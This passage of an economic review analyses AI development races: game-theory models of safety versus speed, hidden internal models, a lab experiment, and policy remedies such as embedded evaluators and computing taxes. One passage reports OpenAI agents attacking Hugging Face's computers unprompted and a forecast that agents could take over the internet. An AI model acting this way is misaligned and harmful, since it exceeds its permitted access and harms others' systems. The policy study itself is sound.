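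A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that gives up a little safety is slightly more likely to win, but its AI is also more likely to fail if it does win. With n teams, the gain and the loss balance when:

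safety = μ / (e × n)

Safety can't exceed 1. It falls as the number of teams grows or as they become more hostile to each other. It rises with μ, because skimping on precautions helps a team little when differences in capability mostly decide who wins.

Knowledge can also make the race more dangerous. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but its safety is only as high as its lead over the next team, divided by e. A team that is barely ahead can afford almost no precautions. The formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2:

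| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% |

However, extra teams can make the race slightly safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other, and so to agree to be careful.

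### Does a larger number of competitors add danger?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

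Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an invented example, AGI has a 40 percent chance of going well, which is worth 100 to its builder, and a 60 percent chance of going badly, which costs every firm 150. Building it is therefore worth 40 − 90 = −50 on average. A firm that stays out while others race still loses 90 on average, but a firm that joins with one chance in four of winning loses only 80. Dziuda explained that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

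The example assumes that one more firm adds no danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about timing. The risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when each one decides how soon to deploy its system, and a worse catastrophe would not make any of them wait longer.

A danger can deter a player when it depends on that player's own choice. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions the argument that countries have rarely used biological weapons because the user is fairly likely to be infected too.

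In Polborn's (2025) model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology, and looser restrictions make the technology more powerful. The loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the risk of catastrophe, so a player that chooses looser restrictions than the rest raises the risk for everyone, including itself.

In this model, competitors are usually most reckless when there are two of them. A small increase in power improves a player's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players, which is 1/4 for two players, 2/9 for three and 3/16 for four. This result holds when winning is worth fairly little compared with surviving. But if a small advantage is nearly certain to decide the winner, every player drops all restrictions, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

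Polborn worked on both models. They differ on whether a third or fourth firm adds danger, but in both, development is more dangerous with competing developers than with a single one.

### A takeoff with three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of competition on AI developers' speed in a scenario with three American labs. The scenario covers the "takeoff", the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

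At full speed, each lab spends 50 percent of its computing power on making models more capable (its research share), 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers. The takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months, and by the end research goes ten times as fast for the same amount of computing. The labs therefore need about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish. Three quarters of the danger comes in those last 3 months.

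Halving a lab's research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to 22, because a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage.

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates at which a catastrophe could happen. A rate of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12 percent, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The general formula is:

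chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−cumulative hazard)

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and a 75 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 139 percent.

Delay gives the labs more time to learn about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it also means they spend longer at each level with models that could fail. In the scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by 64 percent, so delay reduces the danger overall. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add months of exposure, and neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development.

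### When a lab will accept a month's delay

In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay, applied to every lab, would cut cumulative hazard by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later | 0.25% |
| κ (kappa) | How strongly a head start affects which lab becomes the commercial leader | 0.075 per month |
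| π (pi) | The leader's prize as a share of the industry's total value at the end of the takeoff | 0.5 |

With κ at 0.075, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would win 55 percent of the time.

Suppose each lab's business is worth 100 whoever wins, and the winner gets another 300. If the labs are level, each expects 100 from its business and 100 from its chance of winning, or 200 in total. Arriving a month early raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 5, or 2.5 percent of 200. Getting its money a month sooner is worth another 0.25 percent, so giving up the month costs the lab 2.75 percent.

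In return, the lab gets a safer takeoff, but its own models account for only a third of the industry's hazard, so waiting alone removes only a third of the hazard that would disappear if all three labs waited. It accepts the month's delay only if that third is worth at least 2.75 percent, which means the full reduction must be at least 8.25 percent, as the formula gives.

Under a common rule, all three labs arrive a month later and their odds don't change. The delay costs 0.25 percent and the labs together get the full benefit of the reduced hazard, so it is worth taking if it cuts cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 percent. A month that would cut hazard by 3 percent is well worth taking for the three labs together, but a racing lab would refuse it because it would count a benefit of 1 percent against a cost of 2.75 percent.

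The racing lab's 8.25 percent has three parts:

| Part | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality (the lab ignores the danger it adds for the other two) | (N − 1) × r | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | κ × (N − 1) × π | 7.50% |

### What the labs would do without the contest

Gan also calculated how fast the labs would go if the prize did not depend on speed, and if each lab had to count all the hazard its own research added.

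| | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff to the research share he reports.)

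The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when labs race and 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. But if the labs already take into account all the hazard they add, the chance is 33 percent before the contest is removed, and removing it closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

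The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Ignoring two thirds of the hazard triples a lab's whole gain from speed, including its gain from the contest, from 0.25 to 0.75 percent without the contest and from 2.75 to 8.25 percent with it. Either force alone would leave the labs doing very little research.

The order matters less when the comparison is in months. Racing shortens the takeoff by 51 months, of which the contest accounts for about 37 if it is counted first and about 32 if it is counted second.

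A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, and no government is likely to keep one in place for almost six years. If a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the best rule would set the research share at 7.7 percent and leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

The result also changes with the number of labs. With two, the research share falls to 11 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 53 percent. With four, the labs spend everything on research except the fixed 5 percent for safety, and the chance rises to 81 percent. This is the opposite of Polborn's result, mainly because each of Gan's labs takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard when it has more rivals. Gan also tried a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. There, the contest's part of the formula is largest with three labs, and research shares can fall as more join,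 but the total danger still rose with every added lab, up to the five he tested.

### If the danger is smaller

Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the same chance that the forecasting group Samotsvety had given for misaligned AI taking over by 2100. He considered this a cautiously low estimate because his scenario assumes a full-speed takeoff, which Samotsvety's forecast does not.

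| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Hazard reduction a racing lab needs to accept a month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Research share without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Share of the gap the contest explains, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share of the gap the contest explains, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

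In the 25 percent case, the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average than the contest does. But surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the chance of catastrophe. At 10 percent, one month of delay would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent a lab needs to justify the delay even without a contest. Labs would therefore put more than half of their computing into research even if they weren't competing for a prize. This holds whenever the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent.

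Competition may explain most of the labs' speed if AI is very dangerous, and none of it if AI is fairly safe. Labs act on the risk they believe in, so a lab that puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent could go this fast even if it didn't care about its rivals. Grace's argument about mistaken self-interest would also suggest this.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan inferred the strength of the contest, κ, from an assumed speed rather than measuring it. He assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing on research and calculated that a month's delay at that speed would cut cumulative hazard by 8.3 percent. He then set κ so that this reduction would be just too small to make the delay worthwhile for a lab. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points of that 8.3 percent threshold, and the contest has to account for the rest. The contest's 94 percent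 share of the difference between a racing lab's threshold and the common rule's therefore follows from the assumed speed.

The fitted contest is nearly eight times weaker in the 25 percent case, even though customers and rivals are the same in both cases. A year's lead multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.1, instead of 2.5. Data on how much business a lab gains when it gets ahead would give a separate estimate of κ, but Gan used none.

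Other explanations fit the assumed speed equally well. If the labs discounted the future by 2.75 percent a month, or about a third a year, they would choose the same research share even without competing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes work by Growiec and Prettner, who found that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient. A discount rate of 3 percent a year may therefore be too low for a scenario this dangerous.

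The results are also sensitive to κ, which measures how much a head start matters. If κ were half as large, the share of computing that labs put into research would fall to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent. If κ were twice as large, the research share would be 95 percent.

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. Its authors gave the figures "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe. They also supposed that a system of independent risk assessments could lower the 75 percent to about 40. Gan treated this supposed drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and used it to set how quickly safety research reduces danger.

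If the takeoff would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes a 50 percent research share the labs' best choice. This is a serious limitation, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. When Gan kept κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, labs in a 9-month or 12-month takeoff raced at the 95 percent limit. Removing the contest first still closed 91 to 92 percent of the gap.

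The model leaves out some things that would slow labs down. In the model, a lab loses no revenue when it moves computing from customers to research, but a real lab would lose sales. Labs might also wait to see what happens to their rivals' products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms may hold back to learn from others' experiments, although a first-mover advantage can also lead them to deploy AI too early. The model also leaves out the money that a better AI system earns before the takeoff ends, which gives a lab a reason to hurry even if it has no rivals.

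The common rule in the model also doesn't give the best speed for society, because it maximises only the combined value of the three labs. Counting customers, who would have to wait years for better models, would favour going faster, while counting the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs would favour going slower.

### The same contest with a shared disaster

In Gan's model, as in trading, a faster competitor takes business from its rivals. If all three labs arrived a month earlier, their chances of winning would stay the same, just as trading firms gain nothing on each other when they all buy faster links. Sniping resembles the extreme case in which κ is enormous and any lead wins. A lead matters much less to Gan's labs, because being a month ahead raises a lab's chance of winning only from 33 to 35 percent. They still race hard because the prize makes up half of the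 industry's value.

Trading firms and AI labs face different limits on racing. Trading firms stop buying speed when it costs as much as they expect to win. In Gan's model, speed costs a lab no money, and only the danger to its own business holds it back. Without that danger, all three labs in the model would put 95 percent of their computing into research. Buying a faster link doesn't raise the risk that every trading firm will be destroyed, so evidence from trading can't show how strongly such a danger would restrain competitors or how much of it they would ignore.

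## Would competing AI developers slow down on their own?

A trading firm gains nothing by holding back on speed, and the AI labs in Gan's model race even though a disaster would ruin all of them. But each lab in the model chooses one speed and keeps to it. Real companies can watch each other and change speed, so an AI lab that slows down might lead a rival to slow down too, which a trading firm can't do.

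At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) took this exchange as the starting point for *Racing to Ruin* and published a second model of the same problem two months later.

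### Two firms and a safety line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) used the second model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, to ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls. The safety line is the level of capability that safety work can handle at a given time.

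There is no danger while both firms are on or below the line. Once either firm goes above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is above the line, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up. A firm's profit is:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

α is how much a firm gains from its own progress and β is how much it loses from its rival's. α is larger than β, so if both firms race, both earn more, with profits growing at a rate of α − β a year.

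Pacing means developing only as fast as safety advances, at speed g. If two firms are level with each other on the safety line and both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. Pacing therefore costs them (1 − g)(α − β) of growth a year, and they both do better by pacing when:

effective hazard > (1 − g) × (α − β)

The effective hazard expresses the danger of racing as a single constant yearly rate, though that danger may increase as the firms move away from the line.

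Suppose safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year (α − β = 0.1). Pacing lowers that growth by 5 percentage points, so it is more profitable than racing once the effective hazard exceeds 5 percent a year. The table shows each firm's value as a multiple of its current yearly profit, using invented values of α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and a discount rate of 25 percent a year.

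| Effective hazard, per year | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9 | 5.0 | Only racing |
| 8% | 4.3 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 15% | 3.3 | 5.0 | Only pacing |

### When pacing can last

The last column depends on whether either firm could gain by changing its plan alone. An outcome from which neither firm could gain in this way is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh derived two cut-offs for the effective hazard:

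| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 5% |
| Between the two cut-offs | Racing or pacing | 5% to 10% |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 10% |

The lower cut-off is the point where two level firms do better if both pace than if both race. A firm that races alone earns at least as much as it would if both raced, so it won't keep pacing if pacing earns it less than both racing would.

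The upper cut-off comes from the case of a leader whose rival never slows down. A leader on the safety line that slows to speed g gives up (1 − g)α of growth, which is 10 points in the example rather than 5 because the rival keeps advancing. When the danger is greater than that, the leader does better by staying on the line for a while even though the rival keeps racing, so racing no matter what is no longer a sensible plan.

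Between the cut-offs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At 8 percent, a firm that paces forever while its rival races is worth only 3.0, because the rival's progress endangers both. But if each firm would respond to the other's racing by racing forever, that threat is enough to keep both pacing whenever both prefer pacing to a race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, a bigger catastrophe widens the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy a system even though they expect a loss. This result applies when the first to arrive takes nearly everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the second firm still earns profits, and a firm that waits can give its rival a reason to wait too.

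Pacing is harder to start than to keep up. A firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, so the leader has to give up its lead before both can slow down. If both firms are already two years of full-speed progress beyond the level that safety work can support, and safety advances at half speed, they would need to pause for four years and would be in danger the whole time. When safety is too far behind, both firms keep racing instead of pausing.

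Faster safety work lowers both cut-offs, to 2 and 4 percent in the example if g is 0.8. But if the danger grows steadily with distance from the line, faster safety work also makes racing firms safer by keeping them closer to the line. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety work advances almost as fast as the firms.

Nobody has measured these quantities for real labs, and the 5 percent depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If racing made both firms' profits grow by 40 percent a year, pacing at half speed would pay only when the effective hazard was above 20 percent. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in one quarter. The model also assumes that firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they cared about harm to everyone else.

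### Why hidden models make pacing harder

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a rival sees a model only after a fixed lag, and that the model earns no money and creates no danger until then.

A firm that secretly breaks away can race for the whole lag before its rival notices. It builds up a lead equal to the lag times (1 − g), and the rival can stop that lead from growing but can't close it. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead and the greater the temptation. When the effective hazard is below the lower cut-off, no lag is short enough for pacing to last, and when it is above the upper one, pacing can survive any lag. In between there is a longest lag that still works. For the firms in the example, with a constant danger above the line, the formula gives:

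| Hazard, per year | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 1.1 years |
| 8% | 4.3 years |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. The model probably understates the problem, because in it a hidden AI system doesn't speed up the firm's research. If automated research makes leads much more valuable, a lab could gain a lot from a hidden system well before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from revealing internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

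### Slow news and doubts about a rival

*Racing to Ruin* covers the simpler choice of when to stop for good. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would want to stop if its rival already had. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see it stop and do the same.

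If the news arrives late, the firm that stops first makes no progress while its rival keeps gaining customers and adding to the danger. If the news is slow enough, both firms racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium, though there are still equilibria in which both stop. In the paper's numerical example, a race leads to disaster after one period on average, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a period. Racing forever is worth about 1.2 times a firm's current profit per period, and stopping together is worth 10 times. Because stopping together is worth so much more, racing forever can be an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average.

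Doubts about the rival do more harm. Fudenberg and Koh supposed that each firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops. The table applies their formulas to a case where news takes two periods to arrive on average. The first column uses their numbers, and the second changes only the discount rate.

| | Discount rate of 10% a period | Discount rate of 50% a period |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms always race to disaster if the chance that the rival is rational is below | 9% | 26% |
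| They may race or stop if the chance is | 9–17% | 26–72% |
| Two rational firms are likely to stop if the chance is well above | 17% | 72% |

Patient firms gain so much from ending the race that stopping can be worthwhile even if they think their rival is probably not rational. Impatient firms may keep racing even when they think their rival probably is rational. At the 10 percent rate, if each firm thinks there is an even chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4 percent.

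Faster news can make it harder for two firms to agree to stop, because each loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops first. If the chance that the rival is rational is about 8 percent, the firms can agree to stop together when news takes 2.5 periods to arrive. When it takes 2 periods, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about 0.6 of a period.

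A lab whose managers think a disaster is very unlikely would behave like the crazy type even if they were rational, and competitors who saw more danger would have the same reason to distrust it as they would the crazy type.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when the firms stop, while in the later model it ends when safety catches up. If the danger lasted forever, firms would stop only when going further made it noticeably worse. A severe but constant danger wouldn't stop them, and a higher constant danger would make them race longer because they would have less to lose.

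### What people did in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when safety costs speed. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round:

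| Choice | Steps forward | Pay if the rival chooses Safe | Pay if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

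In the game, a player with even the smallest lead wins the whole prize unless they suffer a setback. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. If the maximum risk of a setback is 60 percent, a player who chooses Unsafe once against such a rival has a 6.7 percent chance of a setback but can expect to earn 103. The game is closer to sniping than to the market for AI models, where a small lead has brought only slightly more customers.

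After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. The 60 and 90 percent groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations. The 10 percent group differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added it later and drew its members from a different mix of countries. In regressions that allowed for this, the maximum risk had no significant effect.

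A rival's last choice mattered more. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would turn a 45 percent chance into 66 percent. Part of this difference may come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds were 1.9 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice in the main analysis, but only 1.3 times as high, and just short of statistically significant, in an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs.

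The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one more step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers looked for the effects of rivals and race position only after their original predictions had failed, so both effects need to be tested again on new data.

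The experiment suggests that people respond to a rival's recklessness with their own. Fudenberg and Koh's firms rely on a threat of this kind to keep each other pacing. But the setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, so the results can't show whether a shared disaster makes competitors hold back. The players were also strangers competing for £2, so the results can't show how strongly companies with boards, regulators and billions of dollars at stake would respond to each other.

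### What one lab can achieve alone

A lab might slow down even if it couldn't count on its rivals to follow. Gan calculated what would happen if one of his three labs permanently limited its research share and the other two then chose what was best for them. He again started from a research share of 50 percent and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share its rivals choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the same limit binds all three | Share of the common rule's benefit |
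|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A lab that nearly halts its research achieves about 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab. Most of that effect comes from the lab's own models being less dangerous. If the rivals hadn't slowed at all, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61 percent.

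The rivals slow down a little because the restrained lab is no longer a serious competitor. Their chances of winning are already better, so extra speed gains them less compared with what they could lose. But their response depends on the size of the prize. Gan found that in a three-lab race where the prize is worth less than three times each lab's ordinary business, rivals would respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

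Gan's figure is for a lab that holds back unconditionally. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can choose to hold back only as long as its rival does, and when the danger is high enough this can keep both on the safety line. One firm's restraint could achieve much more in this model, but only if the other responds. If an equally advanced rival races anyway, holding back doesn't reduce the danger at all, because the more advanced firm determines the danger.

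Some labs have now slowed down. Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first large stage of building a model, for its next system until at least January 2027 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay is at least six weeks, according to the Chinese business news report *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (第一财经, 2026). OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest model in September to work on safety, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

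Amodei said the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), so a six-week delay is a noticeable part of a typical lead. The delay would matter much less in Gan's model, where a lab that finishes six weeks after two rivals that finish together wins the prize 31 percent of the time instead of 33. As far as these reports show, neither company made its delay conditional on what the other did, so the delays are closer to Gan's unconditional restraint than to the mutual pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

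## Which trading remedies could slow AI development?

The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI bind only the companies that chose them. An exchange that adds a speed bump or holds batch auctions changes the rules for everybody who trades there. Each remedy from trading has a rough counterpart in AI:

| In trading | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Batch auction | Common dates for releasing or reviewing new models |
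| Speed bump | A compulsory wait before a lab deploys a model |
| Auction of first place | A tax on research computing, or an auction of permits for it |
| Selling fast data to everyone | Immediate publication of research findings |
| A binding agreement to stay slow | A common rule on research shares |

The AI versions of these remedies have no track record comparable to that of Arbitrum's auctions or Toronto's speed bump, so we can only ask whether the mechanism that worked in trading would work for AI too.

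### Common release dates

Batch auctions protect liquidity providers because a lead of 100 microseconds rarely matters when auctions are 100 milliseconds apart, an interval a thousand times longer. Leads between AI labs last weeks or months. At the same ratio, release dates would have to be about 167 years apart to make a two-month lead matter as little.

With more practical release dates, leads become rarer but longer. Suppose labs may release new models only on 1 January and 1 July, and one lab finishes two months before its rival. One time in three, a release date falls between the two finishing dates, and the leader has the market to itself for six months. Otherwise both release on the same day, so the average head start is still two months.

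In trading, a sniper with even the smallest lead wins the whole 9 pence, and a longer lead wins no more, so making leads rare nearly removes the prize. In AI, a lead seems to be worth more the longer it lasts. If the head starts in Gan's scenario came from release dates, common dates would barely change the chance that a lab two months ahead of two level rivals wins the prize, raising it from 36.7 to 36.9 percent.

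If automated research made even a small lead decisive, common release dates would weaken the race, because the leader would win outright one time in three instead of every time. But the lead would then build up inside the company, and release dates wouldn't prevent that. A lab that finished a model in early January could use it until July to build the next one.

The dates would therefore have to cover research as well. If no lab could start training its next model until every lab had passed a common review, a lab would gain very little by finishing early. Such a rule would in effect limit the speed of development, and whoever enforced it would need to know what each lab was training.

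Common dates also have drawbacks. Customers would wait three months on average for a finished model. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimated, a three-month delay means paying about 1.9 times as much in the meantime. A lab that missed a date by a day would also have to wait six months for the next one. Structural biologists cut corners to avoid a much smaller penalty, and the lab's managers would have a strong reason to skimp on testing in the final weeks.

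### A compulsory wait before release

In the laboratory experiment on speed bumps, a fixed delay for everyone left the students' spending unchanged. Similarly, a compulsory wait before release would not change the labs' relative positions, which are the only thing that affects who wins in Gan's model.

A delay before public release would give a lab time to test a model and repair it, even if the race continued. An order to buy shares gains nothing comparable from waiting. But the delay needn't reduce either of the two dangers Gan describes, which are equal at full speed in his baseline. One comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and the other from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. During the delay, the lab can still run the model internally and train its successor. The delay would also lengthen the time before rivals see the model, which makes mutual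 pacing harder to sustain.

Eurex's speed bump suggests a better kind of delay, because it slows snipers but lets liquidity providers cancel their quotes immediately. Similarly, a rule could bar a lab from using a new model for capability research for some months while its staff test it for flaws. In Gan's model, pausing capability research removes the danger of training a stronger AI model for as long as the pause lasts. The danger from the existing one remains, but it shrinks as safety research continues.

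### Seeing inside the labs

A rule on AI labs' internal research can be enforced only if someone can observe that research. Economists had a similar problem studying sniping, because public data left out the traders who lost each race. They could see the losers only after Britain's regulator obtained the exchange's own records. A model's release date shows when a lab began selling it, but not which models the lab was using internally before then.

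In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Two things had persuaded him that labs should slow down. AI progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the internet.

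His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training methods as well as finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

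Banks already work with supervisors who sit among their staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of the others. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six people from the evaluation group METR now have such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

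Evaluators embedded in an AI lab could shorten the time it can race before its rivals find out. But they don't limit how fast the lab develops AI, and they need its consent, whereas Britain's financial regulator did not need the London Stock Exchange's consent to obtain the exchange's records.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further and outlined five principles for legislation. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) would mainly produce information about the danger. The other two, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and pacing the frontier as a whole, would restrict speed directly.

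### Taxing or auctioning computing power

Arbitrum sold a head start and collected money that traders would otherwise have spent on duplicates. This is enough when wasted spending is the only harm. If a government sold one lab the right to release its models first, it would also collect money, but the winner would still hurry and outsiders would still face the danger.

Permits for computing power would slow development only if the government issued fewer than the labs wanted, and even then labs could avoid much of the effect. Suppose permits halved the total computing of one of Gan's labs, which had been using half of its computing for research. The lab could stop serving customers, use 5 percent of its remaining computing for safety, and still have 95 percent of its former research computing. A real lab wouldn't go that far because it would lose its revenue, but the example shows that a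 limit on total computing can reduce research computing by much less than it reduces the total.

Cutting research computing also slows research by a smaller proportion. In the model, quadrupling research computing doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability, so halving the computing cuts the speed by about 29 percent.

A few bidders would dominate any auction of permits. On Arbitrum, auction income collapsed when the two largest traders stopped bidding seriously against each other. With three frontier labs, permit prices could fall in the same way. This wouldn't affect safety as long as the number of permits stayed fixed, but it would if the government relied on a high price to discourage research.

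A tax on hurrying would have to close the gap between the 8.25 percent cut in hazard that a racing lab needs before it accepts a month's delay and the 0.25 percent that a common rule needs. Each of the three labs counts a third of any cut, so:

tax per month saved = (8.25% − 0.25%) / 3 ≈ 2.7% of the lab's expected value

For a lab worth $1 trillion, that is about $27 billion for each month it saves. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the racing lab's threshold is 1.7 percent and the tax falls to about $5 billion for each month. Like the tax on fast trading that Biais and colleagues favoured, this tax requires an estimate of harm. Experts disagree about the danger, and the right tax differs more than fivefold between these two estimates.

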